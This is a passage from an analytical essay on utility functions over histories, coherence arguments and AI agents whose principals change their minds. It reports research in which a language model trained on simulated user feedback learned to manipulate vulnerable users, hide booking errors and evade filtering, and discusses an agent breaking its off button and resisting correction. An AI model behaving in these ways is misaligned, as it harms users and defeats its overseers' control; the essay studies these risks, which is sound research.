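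They tested this on a small grid, with money for the banker one step north of the agent and a stethoscope for the doctor one step south. The father stood one step west and the mother two steps east, and the agent lost 0.1 points for every step. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent, which used this method, treated the career she would name as the right one. Both agents' scores in the table are based on that career.

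| What the parents would say | Agent that learns from whomever it asks | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent knows what its mother will say but walks over to hear it, because its goal does not change until she speaks. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, since an answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

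The counterfactual method stops the agent from gaining by changing the standard. But like the natural shifts objective, it relies on what would have happened under a default policy, so it can have the same problem with Derek. If the standard is what he would have said without the agent, the agent may make him a poet and treat his complaints as irrelevant. It would also ignore a change of mind that its help had led to, even if he was glad of it.

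Making the agent's learning process unriggable conflicts with letting people correct the agent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To prevent rigging, designers have to settle in advance which statements count as evidence and what terms such as "asking" and "parent" mean.

### Language models trained on user feedback

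These arguments concern agents that find the best policy. Real systems find policies by trial and error, so whether they learn to exploit an influence incentive is an empirical question. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely.

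The model talked to simulated users, and another language model gave a thumbs up or thumbs down on each user's behalf. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, then made highly rated behaviour more likely. The researchers repeated this cycle until ratings stopped rising. The 128,000 opening prompts covered four kinds of conversation.

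| Setting | Opening prompts | Exchanges per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 76,800 | 1 | To encourage users' harmful plans |
| Booking a trip | 12,800 | 2 | To hide booking errors or talk users out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | 25,600 | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | 12,800 | 1 | To agree with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and offered them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

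Only some of the settings involve changing users' attitudes. In the therapy setting, users already wanted to do something harmful, and the model learned to exploit that wish. The advice setting is closer to Bob's case, because those users were undecided and the model's messages made them more likely to take the harmful option.

The experiment also did not confirm the prediction that long horizons are more dangerous. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The harm they found came from conversations of one or two exchanges, which fits the clickbait example.

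Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better overall. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned a way to get good ratings that was harder to detect. It discouraged users from travelling, for example by questioning whether the weather suited a trip to New York.

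The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers told the simulated users how to react, so the results show that a model will exploit users who react that way, but not how common such users are. The same training also increased harm in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one several times larger. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators.

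*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a paper on misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences, describes a growing body of work suggesting that training with simulated users is promising.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that harmful behaviour can develop even when the training looks harmless. One of its experiments continuously updates a model on feedback from two kinds of simulated user, one who values clear explanations and one who values practical ones. Both accept refusals and do not reward harm. If a model can become harmful under such feedback, developers could not prevent it by removing conversations in which users rewarded bad behaviour, because there would be none.

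## Why every behaviour maximises some utility over histories

So far a designer has chosen U, and the agent's behaviour has followed from it. One can also start from a behaviour and look for a U that it maximises. In the original voucher story, the assistant swapped the woman's voucher on Monday and swapped it back on Friday. Suppose U gives 10 points for each of those two days on which she holds the voucher she wants that day, and subtracts one point for each pound of fees.

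| What the assistant does | Points for Monday | Points for Friday | Fees | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap on both days | 10 | 10 | £2 | 18 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | £0 | 10 |
| Swap on Monday only | 10 | 0 | £1 | 9 |
| Swap on Friday only | 0 | 0 | £1 | −1 |

Swapping twice is now the best plan by 8 points. This assistant is dynamically consistent, yet it does the same thing as the assistant without a fixed standard. The woman can object that on both days she would rather leave the voucher alone than swap twice. But U does not have to match her ranking on either day, and this U is not absurd. Somebody who looks forward to Friday's dinner all week might well pay £2 to hold the right voucher in the meantime.

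AI Impacts imagines an airline boasting that it has pumped a customer for money, since she paid for two flights and ended up back where she started. The customer isn't worried, because she wanted the trip.

Even the fruit shopper, whose preferences are circular, can have a utility function over histories. One such function gives her 2 points for holding a quince after the first offer, 2 for a pear after the second and 2 for an apple after the third, and subtracts 1 for each penny she spends. Making all three swaps scores 3, and nothing else she can do scores more than 2.

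### A function for any policy

Take any policy π that gives a single action after every partial history. For a partial history h and an action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise,

and let the utility of a complete history be the sum of these numbers over its steps. U counts the steps at which the agent did what π would have done.

Suppose every history has N steps. Each step adds at most 1, so no history scores more than N. An agent that follows π scores 1 at every step, however chance events turn out, so its expected utility is N, and no policy can do better. A policy with some chance of departing from π scores less than N in some of its histories, so its expected utility is below N. The policies that tie with π differ from it only after partial histories they never reach.

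The voucher assistant makes two decisions, so N is 2. If π is to swap on both days, swapping twice scores 2, swapping once scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0. This U ranks swapping twice first, but it doesn't depend on fees or on what the woman wants.

The construction was originally an argument for optimism. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training agents on a reward function learned from a user's feedback. They wanted to show that some reward function could, in principle, rule out all the behaviour the user does not want. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If the agent gets a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H, every optimal policy stays in H, provided the agent can stay in H regardless of random events.

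Leike and colleagues added that, in practice, the reward model must also be able to represent such a function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly, and training must produce an agent whose behaviour is close to H.

### Histories of different lengths

The proof fails if some histories are longer than others, because an agent can then score more by acting for longer. Suppose a cleaning robot's policy is to tidy at the first step and press its own off button at the second, but to keep tidying if the button is broken. Following this policy scores 2, one for each step. If the robot instead breaks the button at the first step, it scores 0 for that step but can then score 4 by tidying for four more steps. The function was designed to favour switching off, but it gives a higher score to breaking the off button.

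One repair is to give 0 at every step from the first departure onwards. Breaking the button then scores 0 in total, and following the policy still scores 2. The same reasoning works for any policy π. Until the first departure, an agent that departs from π has the same score as one that follows it. From that step on, the agent that departed gets nothing more, while the agent that follows π gets at least one more point. Leike and colleagues' version already works this way if a history that contains a mistake stays outside H however it continues.

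This repair leaves the agent with no reason to prefer any action after a mistake, because every continuation scores 0. A different repair is to subtract 1 point for each departure from π and give nothing for following it. An agent that follows π then scores 0, the highest possible score for histories of any length. Following π is still the best way to continue after a mistake, because it adds no further penalties.

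### Policies that choose at random

Some policies give probabilities instead of a single action. Suppose an assistant serves tea or coffee each morning with equal probability. A utility function that gives 1 point for either drink makes this policy optimal, but always serving tea scores just as well.

No utility function over histories can make the random policy the only best one. The assistant could toss all its coins in advance and write down the results, which would give it a deterministic policy. The random policy's expected utility is therefore the average of the expected utilities of these deterministic policies, weighted by their probabilities. An average cannot exceed its highest value, and it equals that value only if all the values with any weight are the same. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gives conditions under which every environment has an optimal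 deterministic policy: finitely many actions and observations, bounded rewards, and discount weights with a finite sum.

The utility function also can't explain how often the assistant serves each drink. If it serves tea seven days in ten, tea and coffee must still have equal utility, just as they would if it chose by flipping a fair coin. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines an optimal policy as one that chooses with equal probability among the actions tied for the highest value. To allow for imperfect agents, it adds a fixed probability of choosing some other action. On that model, an observer would have to attribute an uneven mixture of tea and coffee to error or luck.

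The result is different if the toss is an event in the history. For the mother with one treat and two children, "toss the coin" is then an action, and always taking it is a deterministic policy. U can give that policy a higher score than every alternative.

### Ignoring the principal, or doing the opposite

The construction works for any policy, so even an assistant that nobody would want maximises some utility over histories. Suppose a woman asks for a burger on six evenings and a salad on four. One assistant orders a burger every evening regardless, another always orders the meal she did not ask for, and a third does what she asks.

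| Utility function | Ignores her | Does the opposite | Obeys her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each burger | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 point for each dinner she did not ask for | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 point for each dinner she asked for | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Each assistant maximises one of the utility functions. All three meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and none will abandon its plan. A coherence argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the obedient assistant to the other two. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) observes that language models can also satisfy axioms of rationality and still pursue the wrong objectives.

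The contrary assistant's behaviour also has a second explanation. It might value the dinners she did not ask for and be good at ordering them, or it might value the dinners she asked for and reliably choose the worst action by that standard. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. For any policy they give three pairs that produce it:

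- a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 otherwise, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward function, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward;
- a reward of 0 for everything, with a planner that follows the policy regardless.

Observing more behaviour cannot settle which pair is right, because all three predict the same actions. Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle it either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reversing both the reward function and the planner produces a pair about as simple as the original, and that all three pairs above are likely to be simpler than a reasonable account of a person's goals and biases. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want, or how they go wrong, that do not come from the behaviour. An agent that learns its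 principal's attitudes from her choices has the same problem. If she orders the salad and complains about it, the agent cannot tell from the order alone whether she wanted it.

### Shah's argument

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the construction to criticise an argument about advanced AI. The argument is that people should not expect to catch a much more intelligent agent in an inconsistency, because the agent would have noticed it first. Such an agent would therefore look like an expected utility maximiser. On this argument, expected utility maximisers with slightly wrong goals are dangerous, so highly intelligent AI is dangerous unless its goals are exactly right.

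Shah objects that every agent looks like an expected utility maximiser, including harmless ones. His example is a robot that only twitches. It maximises a function that scores 1 for each twitch and 0 for anything else. If its motor fails at noon, it has maximised a function that gives its highest score to failing at noon. By contrast, a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might guard its motor and collect spare parts. Anyone who infers danger from coherence treats the first robot like the second.

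Shah argued that the dangerous behaviour comes from pursuing goals, and that no coherence theorem proves an intelligent agent must have any. He did not conclude that advanced AI will be safe, because he thought people might well build goal-directed systems, both because such systems are useful and because of how people train them. There was still disagreement in 2026 about what training would produce.

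### What the result covers

For every policy that does not randomise, there is a utility function U over histories under which that policy is best and every policy with some chance of acting differently is worse. This triviality result holds when histories include the agent's own actions and U can depend on them in any way.

When all histories have the same length, the proof doesn't depend on the probabilities of chance events. The policy gets the maximum utility in every history it can lead to, so it is best whatever the agent believes about the weather or the restaurant. The constructed function therefore gives no information about the agent's beliefs either.

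If U can depend only on the final state, some policies are optimal only when U gives every state the same utility, which makes every other policy optimal too. *A simple toy coherence theorem* gives an example, which can be pictured as a night watchman in a building with three rooms. He can move from any room to any other at each step, but he always stays where he is. If he starts in the first room, he ends there although he could have ended in the second or third, so for his policy to be optimal, the first must have at least as high a utility as the others. The same is true of the other two rooms, so all three must have the same utility, and anything else he could do is also optimal. If U can also give points for each step, 1 point for every step on which he stays still makes staying put the only optimal policy.

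The post concludes that people who dismiss coherence because any system maximises something have usually misunderstood the idea, since coherence is about whether a system maximises a utility function over some specific thing. It exempts Shah, saying he knew the claim was misleading in isolation and was using it to make a different point.

Another limit is that writing the function requires knowing the policy first. Nobody could have predicted the twitching robot's next move from the function that rewards its actual moves. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes a similar point about a constant utility function, which gives every history the same score. Describing something as maximising a constant function never leads to a false prediction, but only because it leads to no substantive prediction.

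Orseau and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. They compare descriptions of its behaviour as the pursuit of a goal with descriptions of it as a fixed response to inputs, and give shorter descriptions more weight. A falling stone is easier to describe by physics than by a wish to reach the ground, because the wish does not explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat could be classed as either. But one version of their method penalises devices for computing time and does not penalise agents for planning. Everything may then look like an agent, because any device could be redescribed as one. They suggest giving a goal whose description takes ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ), which makes long, contrived goals much less probable.

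### The axioms when nothing is uncertain

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has four conditions but excludes little behaviour. Two of the conditions, continuity and independence, concern lotteries. An agent that knows exactly what every action leads to never has to choose between lotteries, so only completeness and transitivity constrain it.

Suppose an assistant makes ten yes-or-no decisions in a row and nothing depends on chance. There are 1,024 possible histories and 523,776 pairs of histories. An observer who sees all ten decisions learns that the assistant chose the actual history over the 1,023 others, but learns nothing about its preferences within the other 522,753 pairs. A ranking with the actual history first and all the others tied for second is complete and transitive, and it fits everything the observer saw. As AI Impacts notes, any observed history of behaviour is therefore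 consistent with coherence.

Adding chance to the tree does not change this. The agent's policy is then one lottery over histories, chosen from those available, and the constructed function still gives it the highest possible expected utility. The conditions on lotteries begin to matter when an observer sees several choices between lotteries with the same prizes, as in Allais's puzzle. The theorem mainly provides a compact description of preferences. There are infinitely many lotteries over 1,024 histories, but 1,024 numbers are enough to settle every choice between them. The theorem does not restrict what those numbers are.

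### Choices in more than one tree

Shah claimed that knowing an agent's entire policy would not help to tell whether it maximises expected utility, because every policy does. In a later exchange with a critic, he agreed that the theory is not empty if one also knows the agent's counterfactual behaviour (what it would have done in other circumstances). These statements appear to conflict, since a policy already specifies what the agent would do after partial histories that never happen.

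They are compatible if the other circumstances are other trees. A policy covers every point in one tree, with one set of options and prices. The triviality result gives a utility function for that tree and another for a different tree, but it does not give a single function that fits the agent's choices in both.

The sophisticated voucher assistant leaves the burger voucher alone or buys the salad depending on whether the restaurant changes vouchers back. A single U fits both choices only if it gives those two histories the same score, and equal scores don't explain why the choice changed. An observer who knew what the assistant would do in both cases could rule out every U that ranks one of these histories above the other.

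Shah's concession does little to weaken his criticism, because the argument he was attacking assumes only that an agent is intelligent and includes no facts about what the agent would choose in other trees. He allowed that such facts might show that an agent has goals in some sense, but he did not think coherence alone would show that it is dangerous.

The concession also assumes that leaving the burger voucher alone produces the same history in both trees. If a history includes whether the restaurant would have changed a salad voucher back, the two histories differ, and U can assign 10 points to one and 0 to the other. Once each history includes the options the agent turned down, any set of choices in any number of trees maximises some U, though some philosophers deny that a rational agent may draw distinctions this fine.

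## What coherence still requires when whole histories are the outcomes

The triviality result starts from a policy and constructs a utility function to fit it. A designer who wants an agent to cope with a principal's changing preferences instead writes the utility function U first, and U determines which policies are acceptable. The agent's later behaviour can therefore conflict with U.

The assistant's U gives 10 points if the woman has the meal she wants on Friday, minus fees. Suppose four restaurants each charge £1 for a swap on Monday, but charge £1, £3, £5 and £9 for a swap on Friday. The assistant always thinks she will change her mind with probability 0.38. Waiting is better when that probability is above (f − m)/(2f), where m is Monday's fee and f is Friday's. The thresholds for the four restaurants are 0, 0.33, 0.40 and 0.44, so the assistant must wait at the first two and swap on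 Monday at the other two. Only one of the sixteen possible combinations of waiting and swapping is therefore consistent with U.

An observer who doesn't know the assistant's estimate, but knows that it is the same at every restaurant, can rule out eleven of the sixteen combinations, because if the assistant waits at one restaurant, it must also wait wherever Friday's fee is lower. But if nobody writes U until the assistant has finished, every combination fits some U.

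The triviality result therefore defeats arguments that draw conclusions about an agent merely from the fact that it maximises some utility function over histories, but it does not defeat the proposal as a way of designing an agent. It also causes trouble when developers train a system without writing down a U, because they must then infer its goal from its behaviour, and many functions will fit.

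The philosopher James Dreier, in *Rational Preference* (1996), thought it misleading to say that decision theory tells people to maximise expected utility. Someone who violates the axioms has no utility function to maximise, and someone who obeys them already maximises one. He advised attending to the axioms instead. This is right for people, because theorists construct their utility functions from their preferences. But an assistant with an explicit utility function U can miscalculate and choose a plan that ranks second under U, so telling it to maximise U is meaningful advice.

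### Choices that never look circular

John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) describes a man called Maurice. Offered a trip to Rome or mountaineering in the Alps, Maurice chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. Offered Rome or staying at home, he stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. Offered home or the Alps, he goes to the Alps, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly.

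His preferences seem to go round in a circle, like the fruit shopper's. But Maurice can reply that staying at home after refusing the Alps is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. There are then four outcomes, which he ranks consistently:

1. home, having refused Rome
2. Rome
3. the Alps
4. home, having refused the Alps

Fine individuation means counting outcomes as different because of how they came about or what else was on offer. Dreier warned that it "threatens to trivialize the axioms", because the same defence is always available. Even if Maurice did not care what he had refused, he would make his choices at different times and could say that Rome in May is not the same outcome as Rome in June, so no behaviour could prove that his preferences were circular.

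Dreier did not conclude that the axioms are empty. Maurice's defence commits him to a preference between staying at home after turning down one trip and staying at home after turning down the other. Nobody can offer him that choice, because he can only turn down the Alps when the Alps are on offer, and then he isn't choosing between home and Rome. Dreier calls such a preference impractical, but Maurice may still have an opinion about it. If he doesn't care which trip he turned down, the two ways of staying at home are equally good, and his preferences are circular after all.

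Dreier's solution is to ask. If Maurice was not distinguishing between the two ways of staying at home when he chose, he was inconsistent.

The same question applies to the sophisticated voucher assistant, which keeps the burger voucher if the restaurant changes vouchers back and buys the salad if it does not. Its choices fit a single U if keeping the burger voucher is a better outcome where a reversal was possible. That would mean the woman it works for benefits from a service she never uses. If she says she doesn't care about that service, the defence fails by her own standard.

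Asking an agent about its preferences is less reliable when the agent is a trained AI system. Its answer is also behaviour, and training may have shaped what it says about its preferences separately from what it does.

### Broome's limit on distinctions

On Broome's view, two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice is therefore consistent if it is rational to mind being a coward, and otherwise his preferences are circular, whatever he says about them. The mother who tosses a coin for the treat clearly meets this test, since fairness is a good reason to care how a child came to get it. The fruit shopper fails it if her only defence is that a quince is better after the first offer than after the second.

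The main objection is that this brings values into decision theory, which many people want to judge only whether someone's preferences fit together. They follow David Hume in thinking that reason cannot criticise what people ultimately want. Under Broome's rule, one has to know which preferences are rational before one can tell whether anybody is consistent. Two people who agree completely about logic could then disagree about whether Maurice is consistent because they disagree about cowardice.

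Broome replies in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993) that the neutral position is unstable. If people may draw any distinction they like, transitivity rules out no choice they could make. Anyone who thinks that consistency limits what people may choose has therefore already accepted that some differences do not justify a preference. Dreier's approach avoids imposing outside values, but it can show that people are inconsistent only by their own account of which differences matter to them. It therefore cannot show that someone who sincerely cares about every difference is inconsistent.

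I think Broome has the stronger argument for a designed assistant, because U contains value judgements anyway. His rule checks the designer by requiring a reason for scoring two histories differently. Suppose two women are left with unwanted salad vouchers, and only one of them had wanted a salad on Monday. To score their histories differently, the designer would have to explain why Monday's wish still matters on Friday. The rule allows U to depend on past attitudes if someone can justify it.

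A principal may also change her mind about which differences between outcomes matter. Suppose she cares on Monday how the farmer treated the cattle, but by Friday she doesn't. If the assistant uses her current view to decide what counts as the same dinner, two burgers that were different outcomes on Monday become the same outcome on Friday. The assistant's standard has then changed with her, which a fixed U was meant to prevent. The designer can avoid this by recording every difference the principal is likely to care about at any point and deciding in advance how much each one counts. The designer may still have to overrule either the principal's Monday view or her Friday view about the cattle.

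Economists usually take another course, which is to restrict how the past may affect preferences and test the restricted model against people's choices.

### Pressure from inside the agent

Katja Grace relied on a similar distinction between what an agent does and what it prefers when she replied to Shah. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function but denies that every agent is therefore coherent. To be coherent, an agent's preferences and beliefs have to fit together with its behaviour, and a function that an observer makes up afterwards may have nothing to do with those preferences and beliefs.

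Her example is an assistant that arranges a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 a week for a membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 a week off for using the gym only in the evenings. Its principal now pays $6 a week for a membership without mornings, $52 a year more than the basic one would have cost. An observer could say the assistant likes agreeing to things, or likes prices with a larger sum of prime factors. But suppose it actually wants to get its principal a good membership and save her money, and weighs these aims differently each time. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

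Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are happy where they are, while the other are arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea, and neither partner will let the other drive. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably move once the couple inside agree.

She also objects that Shah's argument is about logic, whereas what matters is probability. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it can make some behaviours more likely than others. Shah first wrote that coherence arguments do not "imply" goal-directed behaviour. His post is now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, which makes it clearer that he is denying a logical consequence. On that reading the two positions are compatible, although they support different expectations about what advanced AI will be like.

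Grace thinks pressure towards coherence can work in three ways: an agent may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors. She expects reform to leave an agent mostly unchanged but less conflicted. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing the exact sequence of trades it has made. It will also waste less and so pursue its aims more effectively, just as a company that sticks to a plan gets more done than one that keeps changing between chief executives with different plans. She therefore thinks that pressure towards coherence is probably also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, and at least weakly towards danger.

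She does not claim to know how strong it is. People still violate independence in Allais's puzzle after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. She adds that this may be a poor guide to machines, since computers have quickly learned things that took humans that long.

Grace admits that it is unclear what should count as a preference inside an agent. She suggests that it depends on whether something tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This criterion partly describes behaviour, so an observer free to draw arbitrarily fine distinctions could again fit a utility function to that behaviour. Avoiding this requires either examining the mechanism that produces the behaviour or limiting the distinctions, as Broome does.

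The other difficulty is that an incoherent agent might not see its losses as a reason to change. AI Impacts points out that the agent could conclude that losing money is good, because the loss is the sum of several trades that were each good. Grace assumes that such agents often do want to change, as people often do when they notice a conflict in what they want.

Coherence would not necessarily make an agent more useful to its principal. Grace imagines an AI that will pay $15 for a red ball on Tuesdays but only $10 on other days. These preferences are coherent, so any pressure to change them comes from its principal. If the principal would refuse to pay $13 on any day, the two of them lose money together whenever the AI shops on a Tuesday.

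The voucher assistant that follows the woman's current wishes may be in the same position. If it simply wants to do what she asks, swapping twice satisfies it, and only she and its developers have a reason to object to the £2. But if it adopted as its own her preference for salad on Monday and her preference for a burger on Friday, it would be in conflict with itself, like the couple in the second car. It could resolve the conflict by adopting a fixed U that weighs both days, or avoid it by keeping her from changing her mind. Grace's argument gives a reason to expect some resolution, but no particular reason to expect the one the woman would choose.

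### The exchange about training

Shah was criticising Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah is broadly right, though the issue is more complicated than he made it seem. Its author later lost confidence in the two definitions the post relied on, but stood by its general direction.

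In 2026 Yudkowsky replied in the comments under Shah's post that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. Strategies that go round in circles will score poorly in almost any training environment that grades later outcomes, and evolution selects against them in animals in much the same way. An AI could conceivably value the circular history for its own sake, but Yudkowsky argued that training would eliminate such a preference.

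A reply in the same thread divided the argument into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously, for instance by acquiring resources. Coherence arguments bear only on the second claim. An agent could instead want to avoid all planning and act randomly, and the most competent way to satisfy that desire would not be dangerous.

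The reply accepted that training could supply the first part. Developers already train AI systems on tasks whose results a program can check, which rewards getting results. Its writer even thought people should expect powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But that expectation is a prediction about what developers will do and what their methods will produce, and it needs its own evidence.

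The writer illustrated the point with a school class that runs a pretend stock market. The pupils want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers and don't care about ending with the most pretend money, so anyone who did would find easy profits everywhere. Another commenter objected that these pupils would soon run out of money and that pupils who traded coherently would then dominate the market. The reply was that this would happen only if some of the traders cared about money, and that whether AI systems will care about outcomes in that way is the question in dispute.

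I find the reply's logic convincing, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's claim as a prediction. Part of the remaining disagreement was about the meaning of "coherence arguments". One participant wanted the term to include arguments about training, while the reply's writer thought people had generally used it more narrowly.

When an agent serves a principal whose preferences change, it matters what developers grade in training. Suppose they grade the voucher assistant only on Friday's dinner and the money spent. In the original story, this would discourage it from swapping twice. But when a swap on Friday costs £3, the assistant scores higher by persuading her to want the burger than by waiting, so the same grading would encourage persuasion.

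Developers could instead grade the whole history and penalize pressure on the principal, but this works only if the grader notices the pressure. Grading outcomes alone would also discourage an assistant from keeping a promise to its principal when breaking it would lead to a better dinner, even if she values the promise.

*Foom and doom 2* traces several of Yudkowsky's beliefs to his expectation that superintelligent AIs will behave like pure consequentialists, which care only about what happens in the end. One of these beliefs is that it is unnatural for such an AI to let people correct it. A commenter doubted that Yudkowsky had ever said that all of an AI's preferences would concern future outcomes. If some preferences can concern how an outcome comes about, a designer could give the agent a preference for leaving its principal free to change her mind. U can represent that preference only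 if it covers more than the final state.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

Yudkowsky and Shah disagree about what follows from coherence, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. The usual argument starts from the premise that an agent which cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another available one. It adds that advanced AI will not make such mistakes, and concludes that advanced AI will look like an expected utility maximiser. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley argues that no theorem establishes the first premise.

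The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has no bearing on whether an agent that breaks its four conditions will lose anything. In money-pump arguments, like the one about the fruit shopper, the agent does end up with a loss, but these arguments rest on further assumptions about how the agent chooses, which might be false.

Thornley thinks completeness is the condition an agent can most safely break. Suppose a woman prefers a week in Norway with breakfast to the same week without it, but does not rank a holiday in Portugal against either, so her preferences are incomplete. She can't consistently think Portugal is exactly as good as each Norwegian holiday, because then the two Norwegian holidays would be equally good, and she prefers the one with breakfast.

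A travel agent offers to swap a traveller's trip to Norway with breakfast for a trip to Portugal, and then to swap Portugal for Norway without breakfast. Her incomplete preferences permit each swap, but if she accepts both, she ends up with the trip she started with, minus breakfast. Thornley answers that she can avoid this loss and keep her incomplete preferences by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up Norway with breakfast, she may keep Portugal but may not accept Norway without breakfast.

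Her choice at the second offer depends on her past, since someone who had started with Portugal could accept Norway without breakfast. Thornley's example therefore shows that no utility function over the three holidays represents her preferences. A function over histories can still fit her behaviour, by the triviality result. The claim that incoherent agents lose out is false in this case if the outcomes are holidays, and it is empty if any utility function over histories is allowed, because then no agent counts as incoherent.

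One answer to Thornley is that he has only found a missing condition. He and Shah agree that, by the complete class theorem, an agent with complete and transitive preferences is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect and at least as good in every other. If advanced agents have complete preferences, the original argument works. A critic in the comments challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem foolish, and he replied that he was working on it.

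A better answer, in my view, is that leaving options unranked can be expensive. Suppose an assistant accepts an offer only if the principal's Monday attitude and Friday attitude both approve. There is an even chance of each of the following offers:

| | Monday attitude | Friday attitude |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | 4 | −1 |
| Second offer | −2 | 5 |
| Average if the assistant accepts whichever comes | 1 | 2 |
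| Average if it refuses both | 0 | 0 |

The assistant refuses whichever offer comes, because one of the two attitudes always ranks accepting it below refusing. But both attitudes rank a policy of accepting whichever offer comes above a policy of refusing. An assistant that chose its policy in advance would therefore accept. It would behave exactly like one that gives the two attitudes equal weight, since each offer is then worth 1.5.

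More generally, if an agent can randomise and no available policy is better than its own by every attitude, its policy maximises some weighted average of the attitudes. An assistant that never chooses a policy when another is better by every attitude will therefore act as if it had chosen weights, as Pettigrew recommends.

Thornley can accept this. An agent with incomplete preferences is free to take an offer it cannot rank, so it can follow the better policy without ranking anything new. The result doesn't single out particular weights or require the same weights in a different problem. But an agent that changes its weights between decisions can undo its own work, as the voucher assistant did, so it has a reason to settle on one set for all the decisions it can foresee.

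Thornley, commenting as EJT, writes that if the coherence argument fails, designers can try to use incomplete preferences to keep agents shutdownable. Such an agent would have no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late, but would still have preferences about what it does in the meantime.

A designer could try the same thing with a principal's changes of mind. The assistant would rank the histories in which the principal changes her mind against one another, and do the same for those in which she doesn't, but it would not rank histories from different groups against each other. It would then have no preference that gave it a reason to talk her out of changing her mind. However, an agent may still choose an option that it cannot rank against the alternatives, so the designer would also need a rule that the assistant must never use resources to move from one group to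 the other.

Leaving the two groups of histories unranked is less sensitive to small mistakes than Armstrong's compensation method, which makes the expected scores with and without a correction exactly equal. If Armstrong's compensation is slightly too low, the agent has a reason to prevent the correction. A slight difference does not make the agent prefer one unranked group to the other, just as adding breakfast to the Norwegian holiday did not make it better than Portugal.

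## How economists test preferences that depend on the past

Economists ran into the triviality problem when they tried to explain changing tastes with a single utility function. George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed this in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They objected that a change of taste can explain any change in behaviour after the fact, so they preferred to treat tastes as stable and look for causes in prices and incomes. On their account, someone listens to more music every year because her past listening has built up a skill that makes each hour more enjoyable, while her tastes stay the same.

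In these models, a person's utility function stays the same but depends on her past through a skill she has built up. Nobody can observe the skill directly, so an economist who can give it any value at any time can explain as much with it as with changing tastes.

### Rational addiction

In 1988 Becker and Kevin Murphy applied the idea to addiction. Demuynck and Verriest (2012), in *I’ll never forget my first cigarette*, restate their model. Utility in each period is u(q_t, Q_t, A_t), where q_t is ordinary consumption, Q_t is consumption of the addictive good and A_t is a "stock of addiction". The stock changes by the rule

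A_{t+1} = (1 − δ) · A_t + Q_t,

where δ is the share of the stock that wears off in each period. If δ is 1/2, someone who has long smoked ten cigarettes a day has a stock of 20. If she stops, it falls to 10 the next day, then to 5, then to 2.5. The consumer knows all this and chooses the path with the highest total utility over her life, counting later periods for somewhat less.

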